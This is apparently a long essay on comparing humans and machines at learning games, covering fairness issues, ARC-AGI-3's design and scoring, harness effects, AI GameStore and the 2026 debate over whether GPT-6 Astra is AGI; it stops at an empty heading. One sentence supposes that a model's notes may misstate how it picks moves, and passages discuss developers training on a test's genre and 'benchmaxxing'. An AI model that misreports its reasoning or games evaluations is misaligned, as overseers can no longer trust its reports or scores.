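There is a good case for not counting pretraining as practice. Tsividis and colleagues attribute the knowledge that people bring to a game to evolution, development and culture, and we don't normally count any of that as practice for a person. If we measure a person's practice from when they start the game, it seems fair to do the same for a machine.

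Pretraining is more like schooling than evolution, although on a scale no school could match. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in less than a gigabyte, and it contains no instructions for playing particular games. A model's training text may include a game's rules, advice on how to win and records of people playing it. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about three billion words in 70 years. Reading a trillion words would take more than 300 such lifetimes, and developers now train models on many trillions.

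A defender of the model can reply that it uses the same pretraining for everything it does. AlphaGo Zero's millions of games helped it only at Go, so all of them should count as practice at Go. If we divide pretraining among thousands of tasks, as we might divide an adult's upbringing, each task's share is much smaller. But the size of that share depends on how many tasks we count, so we again have the problem of choosing a list. Pretraining would also still lower the model's score in Chollet's formula if we reclassified it as prior knowledge, because priors and experience both lower the score.

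The choice of which human to test, how much practice to allow and what prior knowledge to permit can reverse the result of a comparison. In an invented example, Ann, who is 30, and a language model both learn a new video game.

| What the testers compare | Ann | Model | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points after one hour each | 500 | 300 | Ann |
| Points after 100 hours each | 900 | 1,200 | Model |
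| Points after one hour each, with plain blocks for pictures | 100 | 250 | Model |
| Hours of play needed to reach 500 points with plain blocks | 10 | 4 | Model |
| The same, plus all earlier life or pretraining | 175,000 | 67 million | Ann |

Ann and the model are the same in every row. If the world record is 5,000 points, the model and Ann also fall far short of the best human, even after 100 hours.

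The last row gives all of Ann's waking hours and the time a person would need to read a trillion words. Hours of reading are a questionable unit because most of Ann's upbringing consisted of sights, sounds and movements. Measured in raw sensory data, her total experience might exceed the model's. Ann also compares badly with EfficientZero, which learns a game in two hours with no prior experience. Hardly anyone would conclude that EfficientZero is more intelligent than Ann, so counting every hour equally can't be right. We would have to count only the relevant hours, and there is no agreed way to identify them.

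The choice of method depends partly on the purpose. An employer who wants to know how soon a machine could take on an unfamiliar job can ignore pretraining, because the developer has already done it and every copy of the model benefits. A scientist comparing how brains and neural networks learn has to take pretraining into account. In both cases, it seems reasonable to count training on the task itself as practice, since we wouldn't call a person new to a game after she had studied a guide to it. But such training is hard to check for when developers don't disclose their data, and this rule doesn't settle how to treat general knowledge.

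### Reaction times, camera views and nerves

A person and a machine with the same practice and knowledge may still compete under different conditions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven ways a contest can be unfair. The two sides can differ in practice, knowledge of the game, common sense, what they can see, how they can act, how much computing they can do and whether emotions affect them.

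Differences in what players can see matter most in video games. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game *StarCraft II* while it could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from players. People see one part of the map at a time and have to move the camera. After DeepMind changed the program so that it also had to move a camera, one of the two professionals, MaNa, beat it in a live match. That result doesn't prove that the wider view decided the earlier games, but it shows why people asked whether it had.

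OpenAI Five received figures such as the remaining health of every visible character in *Dota 2*, which a person would have to find by clicking on the characters one by one. OpenAI gave the program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly that of a human, but the AI researcher Mike Cook thought it still interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways no human team could.

Such differences matter less in Go. A person placed AlphaGo's stones for it, and giving it a camera and a robotic arm wouldn't have made it a better Go player. Differences in computing matter more. A program that searches ahead is a little like a player who tries out moves on a spare board, which tournaments forbid. Canaan and colleagues consider comparing energy use, numbers of neurons or positions examined, and find problems with each. For example, nobody knows how much of a player's energy goes into the game rather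 than into staying alive.

People also get tired and nervous. Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said that psychological factors were possibly the weakest part of human beings. We may call it an unfair advantage when a machine stays calmer or calculates further ahead than a person, even though we call the same things skill when one human player does them better than another.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that no single game can establish human-level intelligence, and the narrowness of Go programs supports this well. They also conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. This is probably true, but perfect fairness is rarely necessary. We can slow down a program's reactions to test whether it plans as well as a person, but we should count its speed when testing whether it could do a job that requires quick reactions. A win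 for the machine is also more convincing when the conditions favour the person.

### What to report about the people

Testers have to make these choices, but they can report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks testers to state how many people were in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. It also asks for their results, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between their test and the machine's. If there is no human baseline, it asks testers to explain why and offer another point of reference.

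The standard wasn't written for games, but the same details would help there. DeepMind's baseline was one professional with about two hours of practice. Dubey and colleagues used 120 online workers for each version of their game, paid them $1 each and let them play for up to 30 minutes. Tsividis and colleagues paid $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $1 for good play, and left out the results of anyone who had played the game before. Pay can affect the baseline because bored, badly paid people may stop trying. Researchers testing learning also need to record how long each person practised and what similar games they knew.

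If testers publish the whole range of human scores, readers don't have to accept one person as "the human level". They can see whether a machine beats the median beginner, the median regular player or nearly everyone. The Atari figures don't include that range. Rainbow-IQN scored 175 points at Breakout, between a tester's 30.5 and a champion's 864, but we can't tell from those two human scores how many regular players would have beaten it.

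## Can machines now learn unfamiliar games as people do?

High scores on Atari games partly reflect how well researchers know those games. One way to avoid this problem is to test a program on games its makers have never seen. In 1992 the computer scientist Barney Pell proposed a contest called Metagame, in which a generator would invent new games similar to chess. Each program would receive the rules just before play, too late for its programmer to work out a strategy. Contests in general game playing, which started in 2005, also gave programs the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and let them play without human help. In 2011 Tom Schaul, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested drawing games at random from such a language as a practical substitute for Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence.

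Two tests published in 2026 are closer to how people meet a new game. ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no rules, and AI GameStore uses versions of popular phone and computer games. Early that year, the best models did very poorly on both. By September, one model had an almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

### A game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3*, the test's technical paper, describes 135 small games that ARC Prize's studio designed. Nobody explains the aim of the game to the player, who sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

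In an invented example, a player presses a key and a small blue square moves left. The square stops at a grey line, which is probably a wall. When it touches a yellow shape, a white shape in the corner makes a quarter turn. The player notices that two more turns would make the white shape match another one beside a door, and guesses that a match opens the door. The player then plans the shortest route that touches the yellow shape twice more and ends at the exit.

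The game requires the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test. The player has to explore, finding things out by acting, and model the game, working out the rules well enough to predict what an action will do. Nobody states the aim, so the player also has to set a goal, then plan a route to it and correct the route if something unexpected happens.

The designers assumed only knowledge that infants have or soon acquire, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things act with a purpose. They used no letters, digits, pictures of real objects or conventions such as green for "go". Dubey and colleagues found that a game's appearance helps people play it, and these exclusions remove much of that help.

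Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To check that luck wouldn't be enough, the designers had a program press buttons at random for a million steps, and it was not supposed to complete any level after the first.

To check that two games were different enough, ARC Prize asked whether one program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the second game probably contained too little that was new. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 secret. The secret games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so a developer who studies the public games learns little about the secret ones.

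### How ordinary people did

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, and staff asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. The typical attempt took 7.4 minutes. The technical paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.

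ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. About ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The 100% figure is therefore partly a result of how ARC Prize chose the games, and it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

In the published records of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, people completed every level 145 times, or 42% of the time. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The secret games are harder, so the completion rate there may be lower. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the AI commentator Alberto claims that humans reliably score over 90%, which is hard to reconcile with these records.

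In *momom2's shortform*, an anonymous forum writer calls the contrast between human and machine results "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get a striking result. The complaint is partly fair, because dropping any game that people find too hard while keeping games that machines find too hard will favour people. But ARC Prize wanted to find things that untrained people can learn and machines can't, so it needed games that people can learn. The selection is a problem only if someone takes 100% to be the average person's score.

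### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent on working out the rules. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median as the human baseline, *h*. With an even number of people, it uses the less efficient of the two in the middle. If a machine completes the level in *a* actions, its score for the level is

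(h / a)²

up to a limit of 115%. A machine that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%, because ARC Prize wanted to give very little credit for trying everything until something works. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

Each level's weight in the score equals its number, so the second level counts twice as much as the first and the third counts three times as much. The table shows how to calculate the score for a hypothetical machine that completes five levels of a six-level game.

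| Level | Human baseline (actions) | Machine's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% (limit) | 2 | 230 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 256 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 5 | 125 |
| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **21** | **786** |

The machine's score for the game is 786 / 21, or about 37%, although it completed five of the six levels. A further rule caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed, but that is 15 / 21, or 71%, so the cap doesn't affect this score. The overall result is the average across all the games. The paper's formula also squares the limit of 1.15, which would allow 132% for a level and give this machine 39%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's announcement both state a limit of 115%.

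This scale is strict for people too. Someone who completed every level with 25% more actions than the baseline would score 64%. The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it sets a higher standard than the typical person who tried it would meet.

ARC Prize's first scoring rules were stricter still. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of ten players, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize changed both rules in April after noticing that an unlucky early choice in one game could prevent a player from matching the best route, and that a player who beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%.

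To save money, ARC Prize also stops a machine once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The paper argues that this hardly affects scores, since a machine that slow would get at most 4% for the level. But a machine must finish each level before starting the next, so one that needed many actions to understand the first level would score nothing on the later ones, even if it would have played them well. People had a time limit but no limit on actions.

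### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

These are the best-known results on the secret games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models.

| Model | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | At launch, under the revised scoring | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 24 July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Standard harness | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |
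| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Provider Adapter | 3 September 2026 | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported the May result, in which Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. When GPT-5.6 Sol had just reached 7.8%, Alberto thought that models would reach the top of the scale by the end of the year if the trend continued, and they reached it in September.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had completed before. The result may understate its ability, because ARC Prize had time to test only one reasoning setting, which was not the highest. Models newer than Astra have almost no room to improve on its score, since the scale ends at 100%.

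Before the full release, programs of a different type had done better than language models. ARC Prize ran a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with three secret games. The winner scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned, while playing, to predict which actions would change the screen, then explored those actions to look for a winning sequence. The games and scoring were different, so this score is not directly comparable with later ones, but a method so reliant on trial and error would do badly under a rule that squares the number of wasted actions.

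### What a model remembers between moves

Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. A language model doesn't retain anything between requests by itself. Each time the model has to choose a move, the harness sends it a record of the game so far, and the model can use only what is in that record.

ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model write notes and select which ones to carry forward. The reasoning that led to a move is lost unless the model has put it in the notes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves as well. When the record grows too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

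The disagreement began before Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 surprised OpenAI, since the same model had proved a long-standing conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a second attempt, with retained reasoning and compaction enabled. Sol then completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new overall score as 38.3%. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

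ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some around three public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had found a strategy that suited some of the games and built it into the software, much as the programmers of early chess machines did. ARC Prize excluded such help from its official scores, arguing that a future AGI wouldn't need it.

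Retained reasoning and compaction are different because nobody designed them for these games. Chollet made the same distinction in July, when he ruled out any harness that was built for the test or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to all of a company's customers. He conceded that companies with different settings might not compete on equal terms, but thought this acceptable if they reported the settings and the cost. When Astra came out, ARC Prize published results for both harnesses.

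| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning makes a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the Provider Adapter. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

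The Standard figure is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal software. Constantin points out that many reports, including one on her own site, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. When both use the Standard harness, Astra still scores far higher, at 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

The higher figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The players in San Francisco could remember what they were thinking from one key press to the next, and they would probably have done much worse otherwise. Somebody had to add the adapter to the model, whereas a person's memory is part of the person, but OpenAI's customers can use the model with these settings, which contain no information about the games.

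Constantin's title goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3%. If the two results are roughly comparable, most of the improvement from 38.3% to 99.9% came from the model. Constantin also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after Astra's launch, but the two ARC-AGI-3 scores are from ARC Prize's own runs.

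### Fewer moves than the median person

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This figure presumably refers to the Provider Adapter, since a model that beat the baseline on 96% of all levels would score far above 62.7%. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, calls the result effectively equal to human performance on this test.

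This is a different kind of success from AlphaGo's. AlphaGo Zero had the rules from the start and still needed millions of games, whereas Astra had to work out the rules of each game in no more moves than an ordinary person might need. On Chollet's view of intelligence, that is much more impressive than winning at Go, provided that Astra's training hadn't already taught it what it needed.

Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. According to ARC Prize, it wrote down how a game worked as logical rules and created its own shorthand for keeping track of the situation and planning moves. In the invented game above, a note might record that touching yellow rotates white by 90 degrees and that the door opens when white matches its neighbour. These two short rules would replace a long history of screens and would still apply on the next level, where the walls are in different places.

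The program EMPA also learned rules and used them to plan, but its programmers supplied the language for describing them, while Astra apparently made up its own. A model's notes can mislead readers about how it chooses its moves, since it might write down a rule and then ignore it. But with the Standard harness, the notes were almost all Astra had from earlier moves, so it must have relied on them to some extent.

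ARC Prize noticed something similar in Claude Opus 5, which translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. This could be why both models are so much better than their predecessors, but another explanation is that their developers prepared them for this type of game.

### Practice on similar games

The games in the test were secret, but ARC Prize had published three examples for its preview contest in July 2025, so developers could see what sort of games to expect. A developer could have a model invent thousands of similar games, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts. The model would then start each secret game after a great deal of relevant practice, but the test would count only the actions it took during the test itself.

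The paper suggests that something like this may have happened with the first two ARC tests, perhaps by accident. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or of which colour each number stood for. Its reasoning still used the correct colours, so it must have seen a lot of ARC puzzles, or discussion of them, during training.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic finished developing after the full release of ARC-AGI-3. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private test called Witness made up of puzzle games, found that Opus 5 had improved much less over Opus 4.8 on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. A person could do that only if they had played a very similar game before. When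 a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

Ning says that this pattern fits training on the genre, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used, and Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later. But Astra completed almost all of the secret games, which are supposed to share few rules with the public ones, so memorised tricks are a less likely explanation for its success.

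Adults who have played video games also benefit from practice, since they know to look for walls, exits and things to collect, and ARC Prize didn't limit its human testing to people who had never played any. To separate general ability from practice with the genre, researchers would have to compare a model's results on several unfamiliar kinds of game.

### A hundred games based on the app charts

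*AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing machines on a much wider range of games. It defines a human game as one that people designed for people to play, and calls the set of all such games that anyone could invent the "Multiverse of Human Games". A machine would play a representative sample of these games, and testers would compare it with ordinary people who had the same amount of time and practice.

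Some researchers argue that people create games as small versions of the problems they face in life. Some games involve planning a campaign, others finding the way through an unfamiliar place or guessing what another player intends. Children and young animals also seem to learn through play. A machine that could learn any game people might enjoy would therefore need most of the abilities that people need elsewhere.

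Unlike Legg and Hutter, who count every environment a computer could simulate, Ying and colleagues give more weight to games people are more likely to create and pass on. They also think a test based on these games would be hard to exhaust, because people keep inventing new ones.

To make a first version, the researchers collected 7,500 entries from Apple's charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept popular, well-reviewed games and had a language model judge which ones would work as short, simple programs with a score. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then wrote a new version of each. The researchers played these versions and described what was wrong, and the model fixed the problems. Each game took about half an hour to make, and they ended up with 100. People who compared clips thought the new versions played much like the originals.

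The researchers recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes apiece, an average of between ten and eleven people per game. Seven models played every game three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the software paused the game after each second to let them choose their actions for the next. They received a description of the game and recent screenshots, and could keep notes.

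The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. The top three were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but the top six scored too closely to rank reliably. On 30–40% of the games, the models achieved almost nothing. On most of the others, they scored between 10% and 30% of the human median, though they beat it on a few easy games where a simple strategy was enough.

The 8.5% figure is a geometric mean, so it depends on the minimum value substituted for scores near zero, as do Fourati's results for GPT-5. Ying and colleagues used 1% of the human median. Suppose a model scored nothing on 35 games and 20% on the other 65. Its ordinary average would be 13%, and its geometric mean would be 7%. With a minimum of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall to 3%. The models were far behind people on any of these measures.

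Three people rated how much each game demanded of seven abilities. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning or learning how an unfamiliar world works. They came close to people mainly on games that made heavy demands on only one ability, and did much worse when they had to combine several. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason for the poor results, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and other games where timing mattered little.

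### Why the results are so different

The scores of 8.5% on AI GameStore and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from different generations of models. Ying and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 on AI GameStore, and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In early 2026, then, models learned unfamiliar games far less well than people on both tests. There seems to be no published AI GameStore result for Opus 5 or Astra, so we don't know whether the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 extends to that test.

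There is reason to expect Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 to carry over to AI GameStore to some extent. The models that failed on AI GameStore were weakest at memory, planning and working out how a game behaves, and Astra could not have done so well on ARC-AGI-3 without these abilities. It also tends to write down compact rules, which should help in any game with hidden rules. Better memory might also help a great deal, because the earlier models had only their notes, a few recent screenshots and a record of recent actions.

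But many games in AI GameStore involve moving objects, so an action that would have been right can be wrong a second later. ARC-AGI-3 leaves out this difficulty. The human players were also more familiar with the kinds of games in AI GameStore. Someone who has played phone games for years can quickly recognise a new one of the same type, so two minutes of play may measure that experience as much as the ability to learn. ARC-AGI-3 reduces this problem because its designers tried to make its games unlike any that people know.

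The tests also measure different resources. AI GameStore gives a machine and a person the same two minutes of game time, but the models typically needed at least 20 minutes to play them. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions, so a model can take any amount of time before each one. If ARC Prize ran each of its 55 games for commercial models once, Astra's best result cost about $340 a game. The people in San Francisco tried about nine games a session, which works out at less than $20 a game. Astra may need fewer moves than a person but far more time or money to choose them.

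The evidence therefore supports the claim that machines can now learn unfamiliar games as people do for one broad class of games, those in which nothing moves until the player does and there is no penalty for thinking. The two tests don't settle the question for faster games or those that take many hours. The simplest next step would be to run Astra on the 90 games that Ying and colleagues have kept secret. They can also change the rules of these games in about half an hour, which would give testers new versions that no developer had seen.

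## Would learning new games as well as people do be enough?

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar turn-based game in about as few moves as a person. No Go program can do anything like this, which raises the question of whether Astra has what the Go programs lacked. When OpenAI released it in September 2026, some industry leaders said AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, whose games Astra had just mastered, said its test couldn't prove this.

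### Two claims and no definition

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing on 3 September by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that Brockman, when pressed, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left the reporters to decide whether Astra qualified, though he personally thought it did. OpenAI's written launch material doesn't call Astra AGI.

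Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". He had said much the same in March, when he defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that Huang didn't mention that definition in September. The definition was also modest. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, the company could be an app that became popular and soon died away, and Huang put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

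Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and asked whether he had a financial incentive. Huang clearly did, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and, according to The Next Web (2026), Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That incentive doesn't make his claim false. The missing definition is a bigger problem, because without one nobody can check the claim.

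The Next Web says Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, but the wording it gives, systems "generally smarter than humans", does not match the charter's. Brockman came closest to a definition in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery. As Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* summarises it, he accepted that definitions differ and emphasised how a system behaves and how well it learns and adapts.

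### Astra against seventy years of tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which supports an academic conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's in 1950. Those tests include Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Another, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, generates interactive environments automatically and can assess agents of very different speeds and abilities.

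Much of the evidence was missing or indirect. For the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only earlier GPT models. ARC Prize had tested Astra independently on its games, but many of the other published scores came from OpenAI. The society also names long-standing tests of robots, self-driving cars and automated laboratory science, but none of the Astra scores it quotes comes from those fields.

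Diario TI reports that the society concluded the published evidence doesn't yet support calling Astra AGI. Astra could still be AGI, because it may have abilities that nobody has tested. The society also says there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so a comparison like this can show where evidence is lacking but can't determine whether Astra is AGI.

The society was careful not to give Astra credit for other systems' work. A few days after the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. If the achievements of several models are added together, no single model may be as general as the total suggests.

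A new model can probably hold a conversation if its predecessors could, but it may do worse than they did at other tasks. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

### Why it might be enough

The argument for yes is that unfamiliar games test the ability to adapt to something new, which a Go program lacks despite its enormous skill. Astra does as well as people do on games it has never seen, so by this argument it has that ability.

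This is a better argument than the old one from chess. Deep Blue won by a method that was useless outside chess, whereas the designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to make games that no single trick would solve. The standard was also set before Astra's results. In April, when the best models scored below 1%, Chollet said that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Live Science reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the people who solved the games. It seems unfair to credit those people with adaptability because of how they played but deny it to Astra.

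Astra has something the Go program lacked, but human-level intelligence may require more. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, and its games sample only a few of those skills. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, that the games measure "a very specific part of AGI", namely fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He suspects there will never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in the name.

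If learning new games draws on a core ability, a model that gets much better at it should also improve at other tasks. Goldstuck, Live Science and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate* report scores for Astra and its predecessor that allow a rough check of this.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, same harness | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| AutomationBench (office work across several programs) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
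| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks in real software) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a broad average) | 61 | 61 |

Astra improved on the tests that require many steps with software, but not on the broad average. We would expect roughly this if the ability to learn games were real but only one ability among several. But two models from one company can't establish this, because OpenAI changed many things between them, and ten points on one test may be much harder to gain than ten points on another.

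The consultancy Forrester does say that AGI is here, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It applies criteria that its analysts published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. During the ARC games, Astra wrote its own software libraries without being asked. The analysts deserve credit for publishing their criteria in advance, but their first stage of AGI only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which doesn't seem general.

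### Games have rules and a clear result

ARC Prize says that mastering its games doesn't prove AGI because the games, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound. They are also deterministic, so pressing a key once shows a player what it will always do in that situation. By contrast, a doctor comparing a treatment that helps 70% of patients with one that helps 50% would have to try each on about 90 people to have a good chance of showing that the difference wasn't luck.

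Marcus argues in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that computers can check answers in mathematics and programming and generate endless training examples that are certain to be correct, but that nobody can do this for a military strategy. He and Ernest Davis said the same about Go in 2019. Marcus also recalls IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but failed as a tool for treating cancer. He accuses the enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

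Defenders of Astra can reply that the ARC games give a player less help than this suggests. Nobody states the aim, and the player has to decide what counts as progress long before a level ends. Astra's better results with office software also show that its improvement wasn't confined to puzzles. But when a level ends, the player knows that the approach worked, whereas a parent deciding how to respond to a teenager's lie may never find out whether the decision was right.

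So the objection gives us good reason not to infer competence in open-ended situations from success at games, but it doesn't show that Astra lacks that competence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) gave what he called a very tentative verdict. He suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks, but he thought it looked impressive and noted reports that it was a genuine advance. He said the key unknown was how robust its new abilities were.

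### Developers can train for a type of test

ARC Prize kept most of its games secret, but developers can still train a model on games of the same type. Programs can generate such games and check the solutions, an advantage that Marcus also finds in mathematics. Something similar may have happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, since one model used their colour code without being told it. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI trained Astra for ARC-AGI-3 in this way.

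One reply is that people practise too. We don't think less of a student for having done past papers, and a machine that had practised on enough types of game might be able to learn any new type. That may be true, but a test that has been public for months is a poor way to find out, because developers have had time to prepare their machines for it.

A model's score on a new type of test is therefore most informative on the day the test comes out. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, at least two untrained people had already completed each game, while the best model scored 0.5%. Astra appeared more than five months later. If Astra adapts as people do, it should also do well on the next unfamiliar type of test on the day it comes out. If Astra scores close to zero and only a later model succeeds, developers will have done much of the adapting.

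Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who research AI at Stanford, raise a different worry, called "benchmaxxing". Companies can run a test repeatedly with slightly different prompts, software or computing power and publish the best result. This could have inflated some of the scores that OpenAI reported, but it is less of a concern with ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran that test itself and published the results for each setting.

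### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 requires a player to remember what happened on earlier levels, but it doesn't test what the player retains after the game ends. A person who played fifty such games over a month would remember some of them and probably get better at starting new ones. Astra's network stays the same however many games it plays. Forrester says "the learning dies with the run", even though it calls Astra AGI.

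OpenAI or its customers could get around this by saving the model's notes and giving them back to it next time. People rely on notes too. A note can preserve a rule, such as "the door opens when the shapes match", but many human skills are difficult to write down. A radiologist who has looked at ten thousand X-rays can't turn what she has learned into a page of instructions for a beginner. In the Continual-ARC experiments, saved solutions helped models with rules they had met before but not measurably with new ones.

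This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give a machine and a group of people fifty new games over a month and let the machine keep unlimited notes. They would then check whether each player learned the last game in fewer moves than someone who hadn't played the earlier ones, and whether each player could still play the first game.

### Kitchens and colleagues

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the coffee test, which people often attribute to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. To pass, a machine must go into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. It has to find the kitchen, guess which cupboard holds the coffee, work out an unfamiliar coffee maker and avoid flooding the counter. Most adults could do this, but a language model has no hands. Chollet also uses the example of making coffee in any kitchen, but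 he places it one level below what people can do, so he wouldn't accept it as proof of human-level intelligence.

People usually reply that intelligence doesn't require a body. Testers could allow for this by letting the machine watch through a phone camera and instruct a helper who does exactly what it says and nothing more. If the machine failed this version of the test, its lack of hands wouldn't explain the failure.

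Social ability is a stronger objection, because much of it doesn't require a body. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to grease a car, tell jokes and "play office politics". A machine could play office politics by email, but it would have to work out who resents whom and which promises people intend to keep. The ARC games hardly test this, because they have only one player. Games with several players would test some of it, but in most of them everyone knows what counts as winning, which is often unclear in office politics.

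### Playing a game and inventing one

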